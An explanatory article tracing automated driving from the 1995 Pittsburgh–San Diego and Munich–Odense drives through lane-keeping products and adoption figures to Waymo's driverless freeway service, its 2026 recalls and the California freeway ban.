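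The 1995 report gives no count of interventions, although they would have been easy to log, since somebody had to reset the system each time the steering motor lost power. It attributes much of the failure to a ten-mile stretch of new, unpainted highway in Kansas, driven at night. That stretch could be almost a fifth of the 52 miles the system did not steer, so the failures were not spread evenly along the route.

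Availability is a sensible measure for a device that warns drivers when they drift out of their lane, and the government's project was meant to develop such a device. In 1992, 14,031 people died in the United States in crashes where a single vehicle ran off the road. A warning device that works 98% of the time could prevent many such deaths. A car with no driver that performed equally well would lose track of the road for about one minute in every hour. *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* (Pomerleau and Jochem, 1996) still describes RALPH as a system that helps drivers steer.

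RALPH could often detect when it had lost track of the road. If no candidate curvature produced a high score, the image probably contained nothing that ran along the road, and the computer alerted the driver. This check could miss errors because an old lane marking or a long crack could also produce a high score. The check was a simple form of the error detection that the Munich team wanted for its next system.

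Later accounts often overstated how much of the driving the computer did. Freeman (2017), in *The long road to autonomous vehicles*, writes that the vehicle "navigated itself, without intervention from a human driver" for 98% of the journey, although the computer only steered.

### The American and German drives compared

| | Pittsburgh to San Diego, July 1995 | Munich to Odense and back, November 1995 |
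|---|---|---|
| Steering | Computer | Computer |
| Speed control | Researchers | Computer |
| Lane changes | Not part of RALPH's three steps | Safety driver decided, computer steered |
| Distance | 2,849 miles (about 4,590 km) | About 1,000 miles (1,600 km) |
| Share automated | 98.2%, steering only | About 95%, steering and speed |

The American drive was nearly three times as long and covered a wider range of road surfaces, but the German car did more of the driving.

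The last row does not show that the American system was more reliable. A fault in automatic speed control could interrupt automatic driving in the German car, but the minivan had no automatic speed control. The German percentage also covers only the distance over which the team tried to use the system, while the American one covers the whole trip.

### Magnets in the road

Both teams put all the equipment in the car. The US government was also funding the rival idea of equipping the road. In 1991 Congress had called for a prototype automated highway by 1997. As a result, a government-funded consortium of companies and universities, including Carnegie Mellon, organised a demonstration in August 1997 on about 7.6 miles of carpool lanes on Interstate 15, near San Diego.

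Eight Buicks from PATH, a University of California research programme, drove in a column at highway speed, using radar and radio links to stay about 6.5 metres apart. They steered by magnets that engineers had buried 1.2 metres apart along the middle of the lane. Sensors under each car measured the magnetic field, which showed how far the car was from the centre. Darkness, glare and snow did not affect the steering. The engineers could also encode upcoming bends by burying some magnets north pole up and others south pole up.

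Carnegie Mellon's vehicles, including two city buses, steered by camera on the same lanes. RALPH had already driven in an Interstate 15 carpool lane with no visible markings in 1995, by following the line where the concrete met the asphalt shoulder.

Both methods worked, so the choice between them depended largely on cost. A single lane along the route of the 1995 drive would need about 3.8 million magnets spaced 1.2 metres apart, and a car could not use the system on any road without them. Carnegie Mellon University researchers argued that it was more practical to add abilities to cars gradually than to rebuild every road. Dickmanns had argued similarly against buried cables in Europe. The US Department of Transportation withdrew its support for the consortium within about a year of the demonstration, and car makers later followed Carnegie Mellon's approach.

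## When did car buyers get what the trials had shown?

By October 2002 a customer in Japan could buy a car that steered itself and controlled its own speed on an expressway, as long as the driver kept watching the road. A car that let the driver look away did not arrive until 2021, and the driver could do so only in traffic jams.

| Ability | First production version | What the human still had to do | Where it worked |
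|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Mitsubishi Diamante, 1995 | Steer, watch the road, brake | Behind other traffic |
| Lane-keeping steering | Nissan Cima, January 2001 | Keep hold of the wheel, watch the road | Straight stretches of Japanese expressway |
| Steering and speed control together | Honda Accord, October 2002 | Keep hold of the wheel, watch the road | Japanese expressways |
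| Lane-departure warning in a car | Nissan, 2004 | All the driving | Roads with visible markings |
| Hands-free highway driving | Cadillac CT6, 2017 | Watch the road | Mapped American highways, up to 85 mph |
| Eyes-off driving | Honda Legend, March 2021 | Take over on request | Jams on Japanese expressways, up to about 50 km/h |

### Speed control and steering, 1995 to 2002

Adaptive cruise control went on sale in the same year as the two long drives. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, credits Mitsubishi with the first system, on the 1995 Diamante. In 1991 the company had fitted its Debonair with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, but that system only warned the driver. The Diamante could slow itself by easing the throttle or shifting to a lower gear, but it could not apply the brakes.

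Lidar and radar measure the gap to the car ahead directly, whereas the Munich cars had to work it out from the changing size of that car's image. That probably helps explain why speed control reached customers before steering did. Nissan and Honda were selling adaptive cruise control by 1999.

Steering came next. Nissan's company history page *2000s* lists the lane-keeping system on the Cima of January 2001 as a world first, with the qualification "straight-line". According to the technical paper *Development of a Lane-Keeping Support System* (2001), a camera found the white lane markings, a computer calculated the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and a motor applied the steering torque needed to bring it back. In 2005, Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, still described lane keeping as help with steering on straight stretches of expressway.

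Honda combined steering with speed control. Honda (1997) announced a system that used a camera to follow the lane and a laser sensor to measure the gap ahead, and Honda (2000) reported that it had permission to test the system on public roads. It went on sale in the Accord in October 2002, five years after the announcement. *Development of a Driver Assistance System* (Ishida, Tanaka and colleagues, 2003) describes it as usable throughout the expressway system, which suggests that it could handle bends as well as straights. Honda's is the earliest combined system that a maker's own records clearly describe, though a well-equipped Nissan Cima may have offered both abilities a year before the Accord, since Nissan sold each of them.

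The next car to get lane-keeping assistance was the Honda Inspire, in June 2003. Honda made the system standard only on the most expensive version, which cost 3.5 million yen, compared with 2.7 million for the cheapest (Honda, 2003). The motor applied limited torque through the power steering to help the driver hold the lane. The 1995 minivan's steering motor was similarly limited, so a person could overpower it.

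### From RALPH to a box on a truck's dashboard

SafeTRAC, the most direct descendant of the American drive, warned truck drivers when they were leaving their lane but did not steer. It was a version of RALPH, and Pomerleau and Jochem founded AssistWare Technology to sell it. Overdrive, a magazine for truckers, describes it as a small oblong box for the dashboard or the cab ceiling. Two readouts alerted the driver when the truck moved away from the centre of the lane.

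FMCSA, the US agency responsible for truck safety, paid for a trial of SafeTRAC on large trucks. The project ran from January 1999 to May 2006, with twelve months of data collection, and examined whether the device made drivers safer and whether they accepted it.

AssistWare competed with Iteris, a Californian company. Work Truck's *Lane Departure Warning System Now Available for Commercial Trucks* (2004) reports that Iteris was offering a kit for most of the heaviest American trucks. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking calls the Iteris system the first of its kind in both trucks and cars, so AssistWare may not have been first.

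Pomerleau and Jochem later sold the company, and according to Carnegie Mellon University, their group eventually became part of Takata, a car-parts supplier. Seventeen years after the drive to San Diego, Takata's version was included in a new system for truck fleets, described in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Meritor Wabco Next Generation Lane Departure Warning System* (2012). The device sounded an alarm if the truck drifted, weaved or changed lanes without signalling, and left the steering to the driver.

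### Why the software could warn before it could steer

RALPH's 98% was good enough for a warning device, because the driver is still steering when the device fails. If a driver drifts out of the lane once every 100 hours and the device misses 2% of these drifts, the driver will drift without a warning once every 5,000 hours.

If the same software steered with nobody watching, a failure of even a second or two could cause a crash. At 108 km/h on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that goes straight on from the centre of the lane reaches a marking 90 cm away in 1.4 seconds, after about 42 metres.

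The 5,000-hour figure is optimistic because it assumes that the driver and the device fail independently. Drivers get drowsy at night, which is also when RALPH could not detect the edge of fresh paving. But even if the device missed a fifth of all drifts, it would still catch most of them.

A warning device can also stay silent when the image is unclear, which RALPH could often detect, but a steering system can't do the equivalent, because even holding the wheel still steers the car.

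Nissan sold lane-keeping steering on the Cima in 2001, three years before it became the first car maker to sell a lane-departure warning, according to Automotive World. This order is less odd than it may seem, because the Cima's steering did not replace the driver's. If the camera lost the markings on a straight expressway, the driver was already holding the wheel.

### From first sale to common use

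The adoption figures use two similar-sounding terms. In American usage, "lane keeping" now means briefly nudging the steering when the car nears the edge of its lane, and "lane centring" means steering continuously along the middle. By these definitions, the Japanese systems of 2001 and 2002 did lane centring.

The best figures for new cars come from PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between the US government and nine car makers with about 80% of the American market. The table combines its figures, from *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), with estimates for all registered cars from the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). The last column is a later forecast by the same institute, as reported by the National Safety Council.

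| Feature | New US cars, model year 2015 | New US cars, model year 2023 | All US cars, 2023 | All US cars, 2029 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-departure warning | 12.6% | 92.5% | 28% | 54% |
| Lane keeping | 1.4% | 86.3% | – | – |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4.7% | 68.2% | – | – |
| Lane centring | 0.8% | 53.9% | – | – |
| Lane centring with adaptive cruise control | 0% | 33.8% | 5% | 24% |

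If the shares changed at a steady rate between the last two columns, about 41% of American cars would have lane-departure warning in 2026, and about 15% would have combined steering and speed control.

PARTS does not count hands-free systems separately from the others in the bottom row. At most about a third of the nine makers' new cars therefore had one in 2023, as did at most about one in twenty of all cars on the road. The true shares must be lower, because many cars in that row require the driver to hold the wheel. Tesla is not among the nine makers.

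Lane centring took about twenty-two years to reach half of new cars, from the Cima of 2001 to the American model year 2023, and lane-departure warning took about fifteen. Lane-departure warning should reach half of all American cars, new and old, around 2029, twenty-five years after Nissan first sold it, and the Highway Loss Data Institute expects it to reach 95% in 2045. The institute expects steering and speed control together to reach 95% some time after 2050.

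Part of the delay was geographical. According to the institute, adaptive cruise control with lane centring reached the American market in model year 2014, more than a decade after Honda sold a similar combination in Japan. The institute counts only systems that can bring the car to a complete stop, however. The rest of the delay comes mostly from the slow replacement of old cars. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, so a feature can be on nearly every new car and still be missing from most cars on the road.

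Drivers also don't always use the features their cars have. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked nearly 2,400 vehicles brought to dealers around Washington, DC, for servicing and found lane warning or lane keeping switched on in 87% of them (Carrier Management, 2024). In a similar survey eight years earlier, the figure was 51%, partly because many drivers found the alerts annoying.

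### How well does lane keeping work now?

The nudging kind of lane keeping was still unreliable when it was spreading fastest. In *Applying Lane Keeping Support Test Track Performance to Real-Word Crash Data*, Wiacek, Forkenbrock and colleagues tested five cars from model year 2017 for the US road-safety agency. A robot steered each car towards a solid white line at 72 km/h, with a sideways speed that rose in steps from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second, and then let go of the wheel. The car passed if it went no more than 40 cm over the line.

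Only the Cadillac and the Volvo passed every run on both sides. At a sideways speed of 0.7 metres per second, beyond the standard test, the Volvo turned back 7 cm short of the line and the Cadillac went 1.68 metres past it. These runs were on a straight track with clearly painted lines.

The largest study on real roads is *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which looked at continuous steering. Its data came from more than 200 hours of driving in Florida, where the drivers used lane keeping as much as they safely could, and more than 80 hours contributed by users of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Together these covered more than 60 car models.

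The researchers recorded the messages on each car's internal network, which showed when the system was steering and what it detected. Openpilot's vision software measured the car's position in the lane. The researchers counted a deviation of more than 25 cm from the lane centre as an anomaly, and one of more than 65 cm, or any disengagement, as a critical failure.

On flat, nearly straight roads with clear markings and good visibility, the cars stayed within 20 cm of the centre. Dickmanns reported roughly the same precision for VaMP in 1995. In thirty years, the price and size of the equipment changed more than its accuracy on a good road.

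Wang and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds:

- **Perception:** the camera misses the markings or finds the wrong ones. On a pale road with white lines, one car drifted 40 cm to the right and then 80 cm to the left as a large truck passed on that side, and the driver had to take over.
- **Planning:** the computer sees the markings but chooses a poor path. Where another lane merged from the right, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 moved 40 cm to the left and then disengaged, although it had detected the lines clearly. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed centred where its road divided, perhaps because it followed the line that did not change.
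- **Control:** the computer has a suitable path but cannot turn the wheel far or fast enough. On a sharp left-hand bend, the Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 metres wide.

Control failures follow from a deliberate safety limit. Car makers cap the torque of the steering motor and how quickly it can change, so that a fault cannot wrench the wheel from the driver. But the torque needed in a bend grows with the square of speed, and a faster car also reaches the tighter part of the bend sooner. The rate at which the torque must rise is therefore proportional to

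*v*³ × C₁

where *v* is the car's speed and C₁ is the rate at which curvature changes along the road, one of the two numbers in the Munich group's description of an autobahn. At 70 mph the torque must rise about 2.7 times as fast as at 50 mph.

The cars also tended to drift outwards in bends, while skilled human drivers steered slightly towards the inside. The average effect was small, with the fitted line adding about 8 cm of drift at a radius of 100 metres and about 5 cm at 167 metres. The researchers' statistical model shows a marked rise in risk below 167 metres, but the danger comes from occasional large failures, like the Ioniq's.

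Faded markings, low contrast between paint and road, and sharp curves were the most common conditions in the failures, and the model suggests that reliability typically declines above 60.7 mph, which is low for a highway feature. The researchers trained the model on a collection of failures, so the study does not show how many miles an ordinary driver would cover between them. It also counts every disengagement as critical, which puts a car that hands back control in good time in the same category as one that leaves its lane.

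A driver who has to catch such failures would benefit from a warning. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used difficult driving from the same collection to test the dashboard symbol that shows whether the car has detected the lane. The study analysed 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 car models and compared the symbol with openpilot's confidence in its view of the same road. Openpilot's confidence was low in 4,054 of the seconds compared, and the symbol showed a lost lane in only 1,818 (45%) of those.

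In half of the spells when openpilot's confidence was low for two seconds or more, the symbol never changed. The share was 54% in the Hyundais and 50% in the Toyotas, but only 10% in the one Honda model. When the symbol showed a detected lane but openpilot's confidence was low, and the driver was barely steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when both systems had a clear view.

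The symbol may not show everything the car's computer has registered, and openpilot can also be wrong. Still, the Munich team put error detection at the top of its list of improvements after the Odense trip, and three decades later drivers cannot rely on production cars to warn them when lane detection fails.

### Hands off the wheel

Hands-free systems still required the driver to watch the road, and added a camera to check that they did. General Motors began selling the first such system, Super Cruise, in the United States in 2017, and Ford followed with BlueCruise in 2021. Both work only on divided highways that the companies have mapped.

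Mercedes-Benz is only now bringing its new hands-free driving system to American buyers. Selected owners in California get early access in December 2026 and the rest of the country in spring 2027, according to Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. The system works at up to 85 mph and can start a lane change by itself, whereas VaMP in 1994 needed its safety driver's approval first.

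A human driver is still needed. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes a pre-launch drive in which the car began to pull out in front of a fast-approaching vehicle and the reviewer had to grab the wheel. The car also frequently prompted the reviewer to put hands on the wheel when little was happening.

### Eyes off the road

According to Honda's timeline, the company began researching automated driving in 1986, the year of the skidpan demonstration in Germany. Thirty-five years later it launched the first eyes-off car, a version of its Legend saloon. Honda offered only 100, all on lease in Japan. In congested expressway traffic, at speeds up to about 50 km/h, the driver could watch a film on the car's screen but had to take back the wheel when asked.

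Mercedes-Benz followed with Drive Pilot, which won approval in December 2021 and went on sale in Germany in May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The system's top speed was 60 km/h, less than half the speed VaMP had driven around Paris. At 60 km/h, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 20 metres, so its sensors need far less range than they would at 130 km/h.

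Drive Pilot had limits besides speed. SlashGear's *We Tried Mercedes' Self-Driving Electric Car That You Can Buy Today* reports that it needed daylight, another vehicle to follow and one of the roads Mercedes-Benz had mapped, about 8,700 miles in all. It switched itself off in bad weather, which it detected partly through water sensors in the wheel arches.

The American version went on sale in December 2023, for use on certain freeways in California and Nevada. Thubron reports in *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles* that it worked only at up to 40 mph, in heavy daytime traffic and clear weather, with no construction zones. The driver could play games or watch videos but not sleep. The subscription cost $2,500 a year, on top of the price of the hardware.

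BMW also sold an eyes-off system, Personal Pilot, on its 7 Series. In Germany, Mercedes-Benz later raised Drive Pilot's top speed to 95 km/h, but customers still could not use it often enough to justify the price. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the equipment cost €6,000 to €7,000, and frequent deactivations disappointed buyers. Manufacturers also had to accept liability while the car was driving itself.

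In 2026 the revised Mercedes S-Class and EQS arrived without Drive Pilot, and BMW decided to drop Personal Pilot from the revised 7 Series. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was not high enough to make the feature profitable. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved its own eyes-off programme in 2025 before putting it on sale. Mercedes also had a supply problem. Jacobs notes in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the company had ended its contract with Luminar, which made Drive Pilot's lidar and later declared bankruptcy.

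In April 2026, S&P Global described both German systems as still on the market in "very limited availability". Mercedes-Benz's replacement is a supervised system, which covers more roads at higher speeds but requires the driver to watch the road throughout.

Eyes-off driving may return. S&P Global reports that car makers in China and North America still intend to offer it, and Mercedes-Benz is working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h and a wider range of weather. In October 2026 its technical chief, Jörg Burzer, called that version a possible step in the coming years but gave no date. He does not expect the company's private cars to drive without any human supervision until after 2030.

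## When could the public ride on a highway with no driver?

In the United States, the public could first ride on a highway with no driver on 12 November 2025, when Waymo opened freeway rides to some of its customers. The service ran in at least one city for about 290 days of its first year. Waymo withdrew it everywhere on 11 November 2026 and had not restored it by early December.

These taxis grew out of three races in the 2000s for vehicles with nobody on board, not out of the lane-keeping systems that car makers began selling in 2001.

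### The DARPA races

Congress wanted a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, offered prizes to speed up the work. The cars on the long drives of 1995 had carried people who could take over, but the vehicles competing for DARPA's prizes ran empty. The organisers could intervene only by sending a radio signal to stop a vehicle.

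| Date | Course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2004 | About 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | Nobody finished. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went furthest, at just over 7 miles |
| 8 October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | Five vehicles finished. Stanford's Stanley won in just under 7 hours |
| 3 November 2007 | About 60 miles of mock city streets on a closed air base | Six vehicles finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, ahead of Stanford's Junior |

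The teams received the route as a list of satellite coordinates shortly before the start, so the hard part was finding drivable ground between one point and the next. Stanley's roof-mounted lasers measured the ground just ahead. Its computer used the patches the lasers found to be flat as examples of drivable ground, then searched the camera images for similar ground further away. This let Stanley drive faster than it safely could have with lasers alone.

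The 2007 race added traffic, with human-driven cars and other robots on the same streets. The vehicles had to obey California's traffic laws, wait their turn at four-way stops and park. Entries from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and Boss averaged only about 14 mph, roughly a sixth of the speed VaMP had reached near Paris in 1994, but unlike VaMP it had no safety driver.

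### From Google's project to taxis in Phoenix

Google adopted the Stanford work in 2009 and made it a separate company, Waymo, in late 2016, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The project hired people from Carnegie Mellon's winning team as well. Google's founders gave the team ten routes of about 100 miles each on California roads, including freeways, and by late 2010 the cars had completed each route without the safety driver taking over. The team could retry a route until a run succeeded, so this was still a demonstration.

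In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a small Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. The first driverless taxi service for the public began in Phoenix in 2020, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

The service was small at first. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS article, reports 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix for 2020 and 20.9 million for 2024.

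San Francisco came next. Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022) announced driverless rides for employees there in March 2022, and the company began inviting members of the public in the last weeks of that year (Waymo, 2022). It could not charge for driverless rides until the state gave approval on 10 August 2023. Los Angeles followed later in 2023, Austin in 2024 and Atlanta in 2025.

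Waymo took about nine months to extend rides on San Francisco's city streets from employees to invited members of the public, and twenty-two months to do the same on freeways.

### Why city streets came first

Dmitri Dolgov told reporters before the 2025 launch that freeways had been a target since the project began in 2009, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

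Speed is one reason freeway driving is, as Dolgov put it, easy to learn but hard to master. Another is that freeway driving is usually so simple that confusing situations are rare. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a car meets one every 10 miles in a city and every 1,000 miles on a freeway. To collect 10,000 examples, engineers would need 100,000 miles of city driving but 10 million on freeways.

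The early researchers had a safety driver to deal with rare cases, so they could start where ordinary driving was easiest, but a company that removes the driver has to start where those cases do the least damage.

Waiting for permission explains little of the delay. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, approved Waymo's freeway service in March 2024, twenty months before the public could use it. A taxi company can do a lot of business without freeways, because many city trips are short. Airport trips are an exception, and Waymo began serving San José's airport on the day it opened its freeway service to the public.

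### A year on the freeway

KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reports that employees and their guests had been taking freeway rides for more than a year before the public launch. The first public riders were customers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix who had opted in to new features. Jacobs reports in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix* that the app offered a freeway route only when it was clearly faster. The cars generally kept to 65 mph and might avoid freeways in heavy rain. Waymo later added Miami and Austin.

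At the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, said the company had made sure its cars could handle what is different about freeways, including construction and police activity. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies the safety of automated cars, warned that miles driven at low speeds don't necessarily predict what happens at high speeds. Waymo later stopped driving on freeways because of construction and police activity.

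The trouble began in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when a Waymo drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone. Five more such cases followed on 19 April, and Waymo restricted its freeway driving there until it had made changes. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere.

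Passenger Elliot Slade described a driverless highway ride in May to CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Slade saw construction signs and police lights ahead, and the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the highway and stopped in a residential area. Waymo gave Slade three free rides.

Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road-safety agency NHTSA, gives two reasons why its cars entered closed lanes in freeway construction zones. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone. At other times it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, and the car entered the closed lane to avoid them. Better cameras might help with the first problem but not the second, which is a planning error.

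Roadworks had also caused VaMP to fail on the way to Odense in 1995, but its vision system shut down and the safety driver steered. Waymo's cars kept driving at speed, and nobody was in the front seat to notice the mistake.

The June recall covered all 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo owns the whole fleet and could send out new software, so no car had to go to a garage. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed cars that might be in one. Waymo also began to plan around known closures and to give its remote staff more ways to help.

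Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to its filing. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public freeway rides returned in Phoenix on 29 July, for customers who had joined an "interest list". Other cities followed. Gizmodo reported that Waymo said it was also returning to areas with construction.

On 14 August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to carry passengers in a larger area of the state and in a new vehicle, the Ojai (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The commission's staff considered only Waymo's plan for keeping passengers safe. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for deciding whether the cars are safe on the road, and it had approved the larger area the previous November, nine days after the freeway launch.

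Despite its software fix, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 when a Waymo pulled out to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

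Waymo tightened its cars' operating limits that same day, but on 9 November three more drove into coned-off lanes, Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports. Two days later the DMV banned the company's driverless cars from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

Waymo reported thirteen incidents in April and May and eleven in the autumn, and said the autumn ones caused no collisions or injuries. Human drivers also drive into roadworks by mistake, but outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's cars do so more often, because the company publishes its mileage by city without separating freeways. It is more telling that the same kind of error came back after a fix Waymo considered good enough for public service.

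On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a permanent remedy. The other recall followed a crash in May at a junction where police were directing traffic. The car stopped when an officer signalled, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. The software did not retain the instruction, so the car moved off and hit another vehicle. Waymo had fixed this fault by 6 November.

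The California ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*, from early December, mentions the withdrawal but not a return.

### How safe are the taxis?

The city service is much larger and has a far better record. Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas, and Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that it provides more than half a million rides a week. If the 4,488 recalled vehicles are the whole fleet, each car averages about 16 rides a day.

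By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Over that distance, Waymo calculates, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had. The calculation counts injuries to anyone in the crash, whoever was at fault. The human figure takes three steps:

1. Waymo starts with police records of passenger vehicles that crashed in the same areas, leaving out freeways.
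2. It increases the number of injury crashes, because about 32% of them never reach the police.
3. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.

The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo, or about 1,023 crashes against 182 over the full distance. Step 2 is the easiest to dispute, because the 32% is a national estimate and reporting varies from place to place. Without that step, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Its cars had 3 of these, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

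Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on the roads, or one death per 80 million miles. At that rate, we would expect three or four deaths in 271 million miles, and a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

Teoh and colleagues made an independent comparison, though it still relied on Waymo's mileage. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while people often don't report real crashes to anyone. The three researchers therefore read the crash descriptions and judged which ones would have led a reasonable person to call the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities and years. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

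The two analyses agree less well on San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, but step 3 probably matters too, because it helps raise Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. The IIHS researchers used the average for the whole urban area.

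Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so Waymo's lead over a sober and attentive driver may be smaller. Half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on streets with limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests the cars spend more of their time on slow roads than people do.

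Both comparisons leave out human driving on freeways, and Waymo did not yet offer freeway rides to the public during the years IIHS studied. The strong safety record therefore mainly covers city driving and is compatible with the DMV's judgement that the same cars were a hazard on the freeway.

### What the remote staff do

When a Waymo car's software can't make sense of a scene, it can send camera images and a question to a person in an office, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around. The remote staff don't drive the car with a wheel and pedals, but their role is one reason Rodney Brooks doubts that "driverless" is the right word.

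Other staff look after the passengers. They can talk to riders during a trip and arrange a replacement car if it breaks off.

Outsiders know little about how much the cars depend on this help. Teoh and colleagues note that the federal crash database puts people who control a vehicle remotely in the same category as people who only advise it. Remote advice is also of limited use when a car does not detect a problem, because it does not request help and may be deep in a construction zone before anyone looks.

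### Trucks, China and Tesla

Driverless trucks reached American highways before driverless taxis did. Aurora, whose chief executive Chris Urmson helped lead Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks, at the truck manufacturer's request, it put an observer in that seat who was not supposed to drive. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Aurora plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 by 2030. Aurora has called its trucks driverless both with and without an observer, so the plan does not show how many will run with nobody in the cab.

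One recent US rule change allows for trucks with no one in the cab. A trucker who breaks down normally has to get out and place warning triangles on the road, but regulators now let automated trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. California, which had kept heavy automated trucks off its roads, approved rules for testing and deploying them in April 2026.

Baidu began charging for rides with no staff in the car in parts of the Chinese cities of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, a year before Waymo could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The November 2025 date is therefore a first for American freeways and does not establish when passengers in China could take a similar trip.

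Tesla's taxi service in Austin opened in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, who later moved to the driver's seat for trips that used a highway. In January 2026 the company began offering some rides with no employee on board. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Tesla has since launched the Cybercab in Austin, a two-seater designed without a steering wheel or pedals, and that federal regulators opened an investigation the next day. Without those controls, an employee riding in the car could at most stop it.

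None of this gave private buyers a driverless car. The Teslas that have crossed the country did so with a person supervising, and IIHS noted in July 2026 that even the rare eyes-off cars need someone ready to take the wheel. Waymo's cars don't need a driver, but the company keeps all of them and sells only rides.

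## How long were the gaps, and are they typical of robots?

The first car with lane-keeping steering came fourteen years after the Munich van's autobahn runs of 1987, which is about the average gap for a new technology. The first driverless highway rides for the public came thirty-eight years after those runs. That gap is far above average, but it covers the progress from a van that could follow an empty road to a taxi that does all the driving in traffic.

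### Five demonstrations and seven products

Each figure in the table is the year of the product event minus the year of the demonstration, so it can be off by up to a year.

| Demonstration | Lane keeping (2001) | Lane warning (2004) | Hands-free (2017) | Driverless city ride (2020) | Eyes-off (2021) | Driverless highway ride (2025) | Driverless car for sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich van equipped, 1985 | 16 | 19 | 32 | 35 | 36 | 40 | 41 or more |
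| Autobahn runs, 1987 | 14 | 17 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 38 | 39 or more |
| Paris drive, 1994 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 26 | 27 | 31 | 32 or more |
| American drive, 1995 | 6 | 9 | 22 | 25 | 26 | 30 | 31 or more |
| DARPA city race, 2007 | Already on sale | Already on sale | 10 | 13 | 14 | 18 | 19 or more |

The gap after the American drive therefore ranges from six years to one that has not yet ended, depending on the product. The largest increase between neighbouring columns is from lane warning to hands-free driving.

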